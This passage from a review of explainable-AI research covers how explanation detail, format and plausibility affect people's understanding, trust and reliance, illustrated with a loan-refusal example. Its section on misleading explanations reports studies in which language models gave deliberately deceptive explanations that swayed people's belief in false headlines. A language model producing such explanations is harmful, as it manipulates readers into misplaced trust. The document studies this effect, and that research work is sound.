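They tried the scale on 200 people who used a simple program to classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The program added up a score for each word and handled negation badly, so it classified "Wasn't good..." as positive. Some participants used versions that added random noise to the word scores. Participants saw 20 examples, either with no explanation or with a heatmap or bar chart of how much each word counted, and then predicted the program's output for new sentences.

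People who saw heatmaps rated themselves better able to predict the program than those who saw bar charts, although both displays contained the same information and neither improved their predictions. Noise made people's predictions worse without lowering their ratings, though each noisy version had only 25 participants, so the study could have missed a small drop. In an earlier study with coloured shapes and meaningless labels, however, the ratings did vary with how predictable the system was. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people reading reviews relied on their own judgement of whether a sentence was positive and mistook that for knowledge of the program.

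Across the 200 people, the correlation between the rating and the number of correct predictions was only 0.05, which is practically zero. Schuff and colleagues nevertheless report that the rating predicts correctness, based on a statistical model that allows for curved relationships and accounts for trust, time spent and other factors. That claim is much weaker than it sounds, and I wouldn't use the scale in place of a test. The scale is useful for finding displays, like the heatmaps, that change how well people think they understand without changing how well they actually understand.

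### Predictable but wrong

Simulatability measures whether someone can predict the system's output, not whether the output is correct. A language model that said eagles, penguins and ostriches could all fly would pass Chen and colleagues' test. Someone who had worked out how the review program adds up words could predict its mistakes as well as its correct answers, but could recognise the mistakes only by reading the reviews themselves.

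The loan officer has no such advantage, because they can't tell from a file whether someone will repay. With the points table, the officer could answer every forward and counterfactual question correctly even if the lender had chosen the points at random.

Simulatability can also be too strict a test. People often use a system because it can do something they can't, such as spotting a tumour that a doctor would miss. If the doctor could predict its answer on every scan, there would be little reason to run it. With such a system, a more realistic test may be whether the doctor can predict where it tends to fail, for example on blurred scans or very young patients.

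## How much detail is enough?

More detail can make an explanation harder to use. In the apartment study, people who saw all eight of a model's weights were worse at predicting its prices than people who saw no formula. But a shorter explanation can mislead by leaving things out, as a refusal letter does if it mentions only the missed payments. The results of several experiments that varied the amount of detail seem at first to contradict each other.

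### Two ways to shorten an explanation

A lender can shorten an explanation by simplifying it or by leaving things out. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes soundness, which is how much of what an explanation says about the system is true, from completeness, which is how much of what affects the output in the system it covers. The rule that everyone with a high income and a clean record gets a loan is not fully sound, because it is wrong about one kind of applicant. The rule that nobody with a low income gets a loan is sound but far from complete.

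They tested both qualities with a music recommender. For each participant, the system searched about 200,000 users of the website Last.fm for the 15 whose listening best matched five artists the participant had named. It used those listeners to choose more artists, and then used 100 decision trees to choose songs. Seventeen people, none with a background in computer science, listened to up to eight songs each. They had paper explanations in one of four versions:

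| Version | Reason for each song | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | A sample of the 100 real trees | 15 | Yes |
| Medium on both | One tree that approximates the 100 | 10 | No |
| Sound but incomplete | A sample of the 100 real trees | 5 | No |
| Complete but unsound | A single feature, such as loudness | 15 | Yes |

After each song, a researcher asked participants why they thought the system had recommended it. Kulesza and colleagues counted the correct statements people made about the system, subtracted the incorrect ones, and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. They expected the fullest explanations to overload people and the medium ones to work best. Instead, people who got the fullest explanations had three of the four best scores, while most people who got the medium ones scored near the bottom.

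Completeness seemed to help more than soundness. People with the two complete versions wrongly named an average of 4.6 features that the system didn't use, compared with 6.3 for the others. People who saw the real trees expressed about twice as much uncertainty as the rest, and those who saw them without the overview had some of the worst scores. They seem to have focused on the hardest sheet and neglected the others.

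Oversimplifying reduced trust. The three lowest trust ratings came from people whose explanations cited a single feature for each song. One of them said of loudness, "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that." Trust here meant believing that the explanations were accurate and left out nothing important. These people were partly right to doubt that, because their explanations were unsound. They were also the most positive about whether the explanations were worth the effort. Kulesza and colleagues therefore advise designers whose users won't read a full explanation to give up some soundness before completeness.

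That advice is based on groups of only four or five people. The scoring may also have favoured the fuller versions, because people earned credit for describing parts of the system that those versions covered more thoroughly.

### The cost of another line

Larger experiments have measured how long people take to use an explanation. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people online to check recommendations for imaginary aliens. Each person saw facts about an alien, rules about its preferences, and a recommended meal or medicine, and had to say whether the recommendation followed from the rules. Using aliens meant nobody could rely on what they already knew about food or medicine.

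The rules ran from two to ten lines. Some lists defined a new concept, such as "windy" for an alien who is coughing or checking the news, and then used it in a later rule. Others wrote out "coughing or checking the news" in the later rule itself.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, ran a similar study with 900 recruits and two more tasks. In one, people worked out what the system would recommend. In the other, they judged whether changing a fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation suited it. The estimated effects on response time, in seconds, were:

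| Change to the explanation | Narayanan, meals | Narayanan, medicines | Lage, meals | Lage, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |

The last row surprised both teams, who had expected named concepts to save time. The lender could define "settled" as having a steady job or owning a home, and then say that it lends to settled applicants with a high income and a clean record. Or it could say that it lends to applicants with a high income, a clean record, and either a steady job or their own home. These experiments suggest that the second version would be quicker to use, even though its sentence is longer.

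Extra detail had little effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues found no significant effect from length, new concepts or repetition. In the earlier study, accuracy tended to fall slightly with added lines and rise slightly with new concepts. The type of question mattered more. People took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer to judge the effect of a changed fact than to work out a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. A refused applicant who wants to know what to change faces the harder kind of question.

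These results describe careful readers. Both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. That left about 450 of the 600 recruits in the first study and 370 of the 900 in the second. Both teams also measured response times only for correct answers. An applicant skimming a letter may stop reading instead of taking another twenty seconds. Each extra line added about three times as much response time in one study as in the other, so the exact figures probably won't carry over to other explanations.

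### When more openness lowers trust

Unlike participants in the alien experiments, the 103 people studied in Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) had a personal stake in the output. They were taking an online course, and their certificates depended on essay grades from fellow students. An algorithm adjusted each grade for how harsh and how accurate the graders were.

The idea came from a real class in which some teaching assistants had marked more harshly than others. The students felt better when the instructor promised a statistical correction, but became upset again when they saw both the original and corrected grades.

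Kizilcec randomly assigned the online students to three levels of openness. At the low level, they saw only their grade and a statement that it came from their peers. At the medium level, they also read a short description of how the algorithm corrected for bias and accuracy. At the high level, they saw that description, each peer's original grade, and the adjustments. They then answered questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6:

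| Openness | Grade well below the student's own estimate | Grade close to the estimate or better |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| High | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed students trusted the grading significantly less than the others did at the low and high levels of openness, but not at the medium level. Kizilcec found no effect of openness among students who got roughly the grade they expected, and suggests that they had little reason to study the explanation.

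The extra figures may have confused people, since students rated their understanding higher at the medium level than at the high one. Or the figures may have drawn attention from the fairness of the procedure back to the disappointing grade. The study can't distinguish these possibilities. It was also small, with 30 to 39 people at each level, and used only questionnaires.

The study also doesn't establish that the medium level was best for the students. The description reassured them that the algorithm corrected for harsh graders, but gave them no way to check. The original grades did give them some evidence, and a student whose peers had disagreed widely might reasonably have trusted the result less. Kizilcec didn't compare students' trust with the accuracy of the grades, so we can't tell whether the medium explanation produced calibrated trust.

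### Longer answers from language models

A language model can produce a long explanation almost as easily as a short one, so length is poor evidence of how much the model knows. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people treat length as evidence anyway. The study showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o to exam and trivia questions, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right.

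The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and calculating how often the right answer received the higher estimate. Guessing would score 50%. People given the models' ordinary explanations scored 59–60%, while the models' internal confidence, the probability a model assigns to its own answer, scored 75–78%. So the internal confidence contained useful information about the models' reliability that was missing from their explanations.

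In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations in nine styles. The wording expressed low, medium or high confidence, and the text was long, short, or only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the bare statements had about nine. People gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, but became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare statements, and there was moderate statistical evidence of no real difference.

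Steyvers and colleagues then examined what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that it wrote "I am sure" only when that confidence was high. They measured the mismatch between people's estimates and the facts with the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |*c*ₘ − *a*ₘ|

The formula sorts the *N* estimates into groups of similar confidence. For each group *m*, *n*ₘ is the number of estimates, *c*ₘ is their average, and *a*ₘ is the share of answers in the group that were right. If people are 90% confident on average about a group of answers and 60% of those answers are right, the group's error is 30 percentage points.

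Matching the wording to the model's confidence reduced this error and helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But the researchers only simulated the matching, by keeping the responses whose wording happened to fit and discarding the rest. No participant used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to one over time. The models are also old, and the researchers chose questions on which the models were often unsure, so the result is better evidence about how people read explanations than about how reliable current models are.

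Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, report that a medium length helps people catch mistakes. They gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking questions with answers from GPT-5, each consisting of step-by-step reasoning and a yes-or-no conclusion. Seven answers had a wrong conclusion that the researchers had planted after sound reasoning. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into thirds by length. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant judged an answer correctly, with 95% confidence intervals:

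| GPT-5's answer | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Right | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

This is weak evidence for an ideal length. There were only seven wrong answers, just over two per length group on average, so one unusually obvious mistake could account for much of the difference. The researchers also didn't write short, medium and long versions of the same answer, so the questions differed along with the lengths. And because participants only had to say whether each answer was correct, guessing at random would have caught half the mistakes. Participants did about that well on medium-length answers and worse on the others.

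Longer answers also go with worse results in real conversations. *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,851 exchanges between students on a university AI course and a tutor based on GPT-4o mini. The study used another language model to find 1,718 moments when a student was still confused after an earlier reply, then looked at what the student wrote after the tutor tried again. Each additional 100 words in the tutor's reply went with 20% lower odds of apparent understanding and 10% higher odds of continued confusion. Students showed understanding after 16.2% of the shortest quarter of replies and 6.1% of the longest quarter.

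The study is correlational, so it can't establish that the extra words caused the confusion. Harder problems may both lengthen the tutor's replies and make students more likely to stay confused. "Understanding" is also a loose measure, because it included moving on to a new topic without further signs of confusion, which a student might do after giving up. Still, the content of a reply seemed to matter separately from its length. Replies with an analogy, comparison or example were associated with about twice the odds of apparent understanding, though only 90 of the 1,718 replies had one.

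### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the participants had different tasks. Kulesza's participants had to describe a whole system, so they could use each additional part that an explanation covered. The people checking alien meals needed only the rules for one alien and had to search through the rest.

The researchers also measured different things. A longer explanation can take more time and make people more confident without changing their judgement, and a study that records only one of these effects will miss the others. Lage and colleagues describe work by Bussone and colleagues (2015) on systems that advise clinicians. Very detailed explanations raised trust but also led to over-reliance, where people followed the system when it was wrong. Short or missing explanations prevented over-reliance but lowered trust. A designer who measured only trust would choose the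 detailed version, which might harm patients.

The most important difference is whether the added words gave the person information they needed. In the music study, the fuller versions contained more facts about how the recommender worked. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the models generated their answers first and then the explanations, so a wrong answer could come with as much supporting text as a right one. At the extreme, a placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but contains no information.

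Adding sources to an explanation can help. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues found that explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources and visible inconsistencies in the explanation reduced reliance on the wrong ones.

The refusal letter that cites only the missed payments gives a sufficient reason that is about as short as it can be. If the lender added a paragraph about its commitment to responsible lending and the importance of a good credit history, the letter might seem more thorough, but the applicant would learn nothing more about the decision. Adding the eight-word sentence "Your income was also too low for approval" would supply the missing fact.

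### Detail on request

Since people need different amounts of detail, a system could start with a short explanation and let them ask for more. Kulesza and colleagues suggest this because few of their participants consulted the overview of the recommender, but half of those who did described the process correctly. Kizilcec suggests offering to explain the procedure to people whose results disappoint them.

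*Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) compared summaries with detailed explanations of the data used to train AI systems, in a study with 32 people. It presented each either all at once or in parts that people could open as they wished, which is called progressive disclosure. The detailed explanations took more mental effort, but people preferred them and gave higher ratings for trust, fairness and their own understanding. Progressive disclosure did not effectively reduce the effort, but it made people feel that they had learned more.

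According to a web page about the study *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), progressive disclosure means the detailed version takes about as much effort to read as the summaries. The published paper's findings don't support this.

The higher ratings don't show that people understood more. In *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, Anik and Bunt (2026) warn that detailed explanations may have inflated people's sense of understanding. Participants also wrote criticisms of the AI systems, but Anik and Bunt call the accuracy of those criticisms a limited measure of understanding, because people could draw different but defensible conclusions from the same facts. Even for the detailed versions, effort averaged a moderate 3.5 on a seven-point scale, so progressive disclosure may have had little effort to reduce. It might help more with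 much longer explanations.

The format can matter as well as the amount of detail. In an earlier study with 39 people, Anik and Bunt presented information about the training data of an automated hiring system either as a story or as questions and answers. The format affected what people criticised about the system and how accurate their criticisms were.

People could directly control how much detail a language model gives. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) gave 16 people, mostly academics, a chatbot with a slider that set the complexity of its answers to one of five levels. Thirteen valued the flexibility, but ten wanted the levels to be more distinct. They then had several models from 2025 answer 98 scientific questions at all five levels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but its use of technical vocabulary rose at every step for only 46% of the questions,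 and the number of separate facts rose at every step for only 33%. Length rose much more reliably, so moving such a slider up would usually give a longer answer but would not always add information.

Offering detail on request also depends on people realising that they need it. Every participant in the music study had a full list of the information the recommender used, but each of them at some point assumed that it used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice. An applicant who reads only about the missed payments has no obvious reason to open a link marked "more details", because the explanation already seems complete. The initial explanation therefore has to include both the low income and the missed payments, and make clear that fixing only one would not have been enough. The points table can go behind the link.

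## Does trust follow the quality of the explanation?

The refused applicant would learn nothing about the decision from a paragraph about responsible lending, but might still trust the lender more after reading it. That would depend on whether people trust an explanation for what it contains or merely because they were given one. Many studies can't settle this because they only compare people who received an explanation with people who received none.

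### A weak link on average

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024, mostly about systems that don't generate text or images. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). They call this "moderate" in the abstract, but on the scale they use in the paper, anything from 0.1 to 0.3 is weak. Explainability therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.196² ≈ 0.04).

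The narrow interval describes only the average. Results varied a good deal between studies, and chance explains only about a fifth of that variation. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, the spread that Atf and Lewis report puts most of them between 0 and 0.4. A designer who adds an explanation can't tell from the average whether trust will rise noticeably or not at all.

Some individual studies show why the results vary. In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (2021), Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues showed 750 people a video of a symptom-checking chatbot diagnosing either migraine or temporal arteritis, a much less familiar disease. The type of explanation had no significant effect on trust for either disease, but the disease itself often did. The researchers suggest that explanations matter more when people know little about the disease, but the result for temporal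 arteritis (P = 0.09) only slightly supports this. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), people trusted causal explanations less than counterfactual ones or plain descriptions that explained nothing. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which people using a tool to estimate their carbon footprint cared little about the detailed account of its calculations. They trusted it mainly because researchers, not a company, had made it.

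Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that explanations improve trust. Suppose one lender uses a points table that predicts default well and another uses points chosen at random. Without explanations, loan officers at both lenders rate their trust at 4 out of 7. With explanations, both groups rate it at 5. Explanations and trust are then positively correlated, but the officers still trust the random table as much as the good one. To find out whether explanations improve calibration, a researcher has to compare two differences:

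(trust in the good model − trust in the bad model, with explanations) − (the same difference, without explanations)

Here the answer is (5 − 5) − (4 − 4) = 0. Calculating this figure requires comparing at least two models and checking how reliable each one is. Explanations may even make calibration worse. Atf and Lewis describe a study by Ayoub and colleagues in which explanations of a model's predictions raised trust more for false claims than for true ones.

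### Empty explanations

In 1978, in the best-known experiment on empty explanations, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked 120 people who were about to use a library photocopier to let them go first. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports that when the favour was small (letting someone copy five pages), 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher said "because I'm in a rush". But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone using a photocopier.

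Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) point out in *Beyond Satisfaction* that people in Langer's photocopier study accepted poor excuses for smaller inconveniences, and that Langer's team expected them to consider a reason carefully only when something prompted them to. A refused loan is more than a small inconvenience, so the applicant may judge the lender's reasons more critically than the people at the photocopier judged the excuses they heard.

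Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea on an app that recommends meals. They asked 30 people, all with a background in IT, to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten read how the app used age, weight and height to calculate calorie needs, and how certain each recommendation was.

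The median answer to four of the five questions about trust was 4 out of 5 in both groups that saw explanations. On the fifth, whether people trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, the median was 3 with no explanation, 4 with an empty one and 5 with a real one. Before answering these questions, participants chose meals from the app, which recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four of the ten people in each of the other two groups did. With groups this small, these differences could easily arise by chance, and the participants had nothing at stake.

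Later studies disagree on how strong the effect is. Shymanski and colleagues describe a study by Pias and colleagues in which empty explanations greatly increased people's agreement with an AI classifier. They also describe one by Bingjie Liu in which empty explanations raised trust only when people thought a human had written them.

### Satisfying but useless

The same three researchers compared empty and useful explanations in *Beyond Satisfaction* and in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025). The second of these used chess puzzles. After a wrong move in the practice round, an assistant showed people the best move. One group received no explanation of it. Another read an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third read a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved new puzzles without help. Scores were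 higher for solving a puzzle quickly and in few moves:

| Explanation | Average score in practice | Average score in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

People who read useful explanations did significantly better on the test than those who read empty ones, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the assistant or how well they thought it explained things. Only 96 people answered those questions, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Empty explanations were also no more satisfying than none, contrary to what Shymanski and colleagues expected. They suspect that the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

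The other experiment asked 189 people to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to claim their Social Security pension. Useful explanations again led to smaller errors in the test than empty ones, but people rated the two as equally satisfying, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown which was better. However, satisfaction isn't the same as trust, and these explanations taught people a skill rather than helping them judge whether the assistant was reliable.

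Ratings of the text itself can mislead in a similar way. Some developers now use language models to turn SHAP values into prose, then score it for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations from one such method, which had scored well, helped with forecasts of a household's electricity use. The judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, not people.

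The explanations did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy in any of four tasks. In a fifth task, which was to spot forecasts based on corrupted data, the judges caught 30% without explanations but only 15% with them. In one experiment, the judges' average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.95 out of 5 when they saw an explanation. It also rose, to 3.90, when the explanation belonged to a different forecast, though that increase fell just short of statistical significance. Lukassen and colleagues call this pattern the quality–usefulness gap.

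The changes in confidence are very small, and the models that judged the explanations had also written them. Language models may react to a fluent paragraph differently from people. The study is a good reason to repeat the fifth task with human readers, but it isn't evidence about human trust.

### Misleading explanations

A misleading explanation gives people false or irrelevant reasons to believe something. Lakkaraju and Bastani studied such explanations in 2020, before chatbots were common. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) says the 2020 study showed that someone could design explanations of a conventional model to mislead even experts.

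Language models make such explanations much easier to produce. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people judged either news headlines or trivia statements. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) and could change each rating after seeing an AI system's verdict. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some people saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation GPT-3 had written for it.

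For false headlines, a wrong verdict raised belief by an estimated 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation by a further 0.72. In both cases, the verdict alone had more than twice the effect of adding the explanation. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better protected. Those who said they knew a lot about a headline's topic were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation.

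Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings by about 0.3 to 0.4 points more than honest ones did. They hadn't planned this comparison, and the difference may arise because someone who already doubts a false headline has little reason to change their rating when an honest explanation agrees with them, whereas a deceptive one gives them something new to consider. The result therefore doesn't show that lies are inherently more persuasive.

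The study also gets one of its own examples backwards. It treats the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true and labels an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. The example is one of the trivia statements, so it doesn't affect the results for headlines, but it makes the trivia half of the study harder to rely on.

Fan and colleagues tested more recent language models with over 200 people. Participants trusted correct answers with honest explanations and wrong answers with deliberately misleading explanations almost equally. Misplaced trust was worst on hard questions and smaller in subjects such as mathematics, where readers could more easily follow the logic themselves. Trust in each answer depended mainly on its explanation and little on earlier tasks, although people who repeatedly caught misleading explanations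 gradually became more wary.

In the formula above, the difference between trust in good and bad output was therefore close to zero when a bad answer came with a well-made explanation. This doesn't show that ordinary explanations are equally harmful, since most aren't designed to deceive.

### Flawed reasoning

Reasoning traces can contain mistakes even when nobody intends to mislead. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied whether readers notice. They showed 800 people a picture and a short description of a situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's reasoning. Each person saw only one case. Some traces were sound, while the researchers had edited others to leave out a necessary step, contradict themselves, or include an invented detail. Everyone said whether the reasoning contained an error, and then rated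 from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar ones:

| Reasoning trace | Readers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Missing steps were by far the hardest to notice. The 39.4% figure is less impressive than it looks, since 15.5% of readers reported an error where there was none. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common mistake in unedited traces from six models. A refusal letter that leaves out the low income is also missing a step.

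Trust had a correlation of 0.82 with agreement and a weaker one of −0.45 with noticing an error. Park and colleagues conclude that people often trust a model because they agree with its answer, regardless of the quality of its reasoning. Their evidence that agreement leads to trust is strong, though people answered the questions about trust and agreement one after the other, which may have made the answers more alike. But they go too far in dismissing the quality of the reasoning, since average trust fell by about a point when the reasoning contained contradictions or invented details.

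The effect of a flawed trace on trust seems to depend on whether readers notice the flaw. Among people who read a flawed trace, the average trust rating was 1.99 for those who reported an error and 3.12 for those who didn't, which is close to the 3.23 for sound traces. Noticing the error may not have caused the lower trust, because people who already disliked the verdict may have searched harder for mistakes. Participants were also asked directly about errors, so readers in everyday life probably notice fewer.

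The wording of a trace affected how closely people checked it. They reported an error in 50% of traces with cautious wording, such as "might" and "perhaps", and in 41% of traces with confident wording, such as "definitely". Their trust ratings hardly changed, so a survey about trust would have missed this effect.

Moral verdicts are an unusual test because nobody can look up the correct answer. Agreement may count for less when people can check the output. But in *Trust Me on This* (2026), people saw two answers to the same factual question, both written by a language model from retrieved documents, and did not always trust the objectively better one more. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when the sources give the answer little support.

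### Telling people about a model's limits

A more direct way to prevent misplaced trust is to tell people where the system fails. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK, having published their hypotheses beforehand. The participants, who were not medical experts, assessed an AI system that examined photographs of skin lesions for signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. For each of 15 photographs, they saw how likely the system considered melanoma, a score for how reliable its prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it most. They had first read one of five introductions:

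- one with no example predictions
- one with two predictions the system was confident about
- one with two predictions it was unsure about
- one with an example of each kind
- one with an example of each kind, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction

Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction, and the researchers compared those ratings with six measures of the system's performance. Only the introduction with the demonstration reliably changed calibration compared with the introduction without examples, and only on three of the six measures. That introduction made no difference to participants' answers on a general questionnaire about trust in the system after the researchers controlled for other differences between participants, such as how much they tended to trust AI. It made little difference whether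 the examples showed the system at its best or its worst.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Which of the five sets of photographs a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. But most of those gaps depend on how well the system did on the person's own set, so they would have differed between sets even if everyone had given the same rating. In the trust ratings themselves, the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction another 5.4%, so the two mattered about equally.

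People's trust also didn't become better calibrated as they worked through the 15 cases, perhaps because nobody told them which predictions were correct. A loan officer also lacks this feedback when making a decision, and may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

### When a bad explanation does lower trust

Some experiments found that people trust a system less when its explanations are bad. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) used a system that classified images and explained each result. People significantly underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, even though they could see how it performed. In the music study described earlier, the people whose explanations kept returning to a single feature, such as loudness, reported the lowest trust.

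In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Some received bogus explanations of the AI's prediction, designed to sound plausible without being faithful. Fewer people followed the AI in this group than in the group without explanations, and participants generally preferred their own intuition.

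Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations misled people less about false headlines when the verdict didn't follow from the explanation, even if every statement in it were true. Belief in those headlines was about 0.35 points lower than with deceptive explanations that did logically support the verdict. On true headlines, the difference wasn't significant.

These cases probably differ from the others in whether readers had something to compare the explanation with. Most people can tell whether the highlighted part of a picture has anything to do with the object in it, whether a reason supports a conclusion, or whether they like a song. The people using the meal app had no independent way to work out the best diet, and readers of a trace with a missing step would have had to supply the step themselves. No experiment has tested this account across all these tasks, but it fits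 most of the results.

The refused applicant would probably be suspicious of a letter that blamed their steady job, since most people know that lenders like steady jobs. They would have no such reason to doubt a letter that cited only the missed payments.

When trust does respond to a strange explanation, it may move in the wrong direction, because it follows the explanation's plausibility rather than the system's accuracy. The model that sorted religious posts by the word "Posting" deserved less trust, and an honest explanation would have revealed that. But the image system that Nourani and colleagues studied was more accurate than people thought, and its odd explanations led them to trust it too little. In both cases, the explanation conflicts with how a person would approach the task, which is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish that the system performs badly.

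### What people say and what they do

Most of these experiments measured trust by asking about it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that reliance involves deciding case by case whether to follow a system. A single rating can't show how well someone makes those decisions. Suppose a lender's score is right on eight of ten files. Two loan officers each rate their trust in it at 5 out of 7 and follow it on eight files. The first follows it on the eight files where it is right. The second follows it on six of those and on the two where it is wrong. Their trust ratings and overall rates of reliance are identical, but only the first officer relies on the score appropriately.

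Asking more specific questions about trust may not help much. In the skin-lesion study, people separately rated how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was, and how accurate they thought it was. The correlations between the three ratings were 0.87 or higher, so people seem to have treated the three questions as nearly the same.

Trust can also change without any visible change in behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that helps people check a language model's answers about research papers by showing its claims alongside the evidence for them. The 26 participants trusted the model significantly less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but they did not rely on the model significantly less and were no less confident. They may have become more sceptical of the model but felt reassured by an interface that let them check it. With so few participants, the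 study may also have missed a real change in reliance.

Explanations can even strengthen reliance on output that people have good reason to distrust. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate six job applicants using CVs and an AI system's scores. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also received explanations of the scores. The researchers measured trust by questionnaire and behaviour by how far each person's final rating was from the system's score.

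People trusted the system less when its scores were wrong, and moved further from those scores, so they had noticed at least part of the problem. But those who saw explanations stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who didn't. When the scores were accurate, explanations made little difference to behaviour. The explanations seem to have made the low scores look justified, whereas Hunsicker and colleagues had expected them to make the mistakes more obvious by drawing attention to a mismatch with the CV.

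## When can an explanation improve a decision?

In the study of job applicants, explanations kept people closer to scores that were 40% too low, which made some decisions worse. An explanation improves a decision only if it leads someone to a better choice than they would have made without it. Researchers have studied when this is possible by asking what information an explanation adds and whether it lets people check the output.

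### What information is worth

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) treats an explanation as a signal and values it by how much it improves the results of a particular decision. The paper describes a decision task by the available actions, the possible states of the world, how good each action is in each state (its utility), and how likely each state is before any evidence is seen. In a loan decision, for example, the actions are to lend or refuse, and the states are that the applicant would repay or default.

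Suppose the lender gains $1,000 from a loan that is repaid and loses $4,000 on a default, and 70% of applicants would repay. Lending to everyone loses an average of $500 per applicant, so an officer who knows nothing else should refuse everyone and make $0. Now suppose half of the applicants have clean payment records and 90% of those would repay, compared with 50% of the rest. Lending only to people with clean records makes an average of $500 per loan, so the payment record is worth $250 per applicant.

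This calculation assumes an ideal agent, who knows exactly how often each signal goes with each state and always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. In symbols, the agent's expected score without a signal, and with a signal *V*, is:

*R*(∅) = max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

*R*(*V*) = E[ max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *V*] ]

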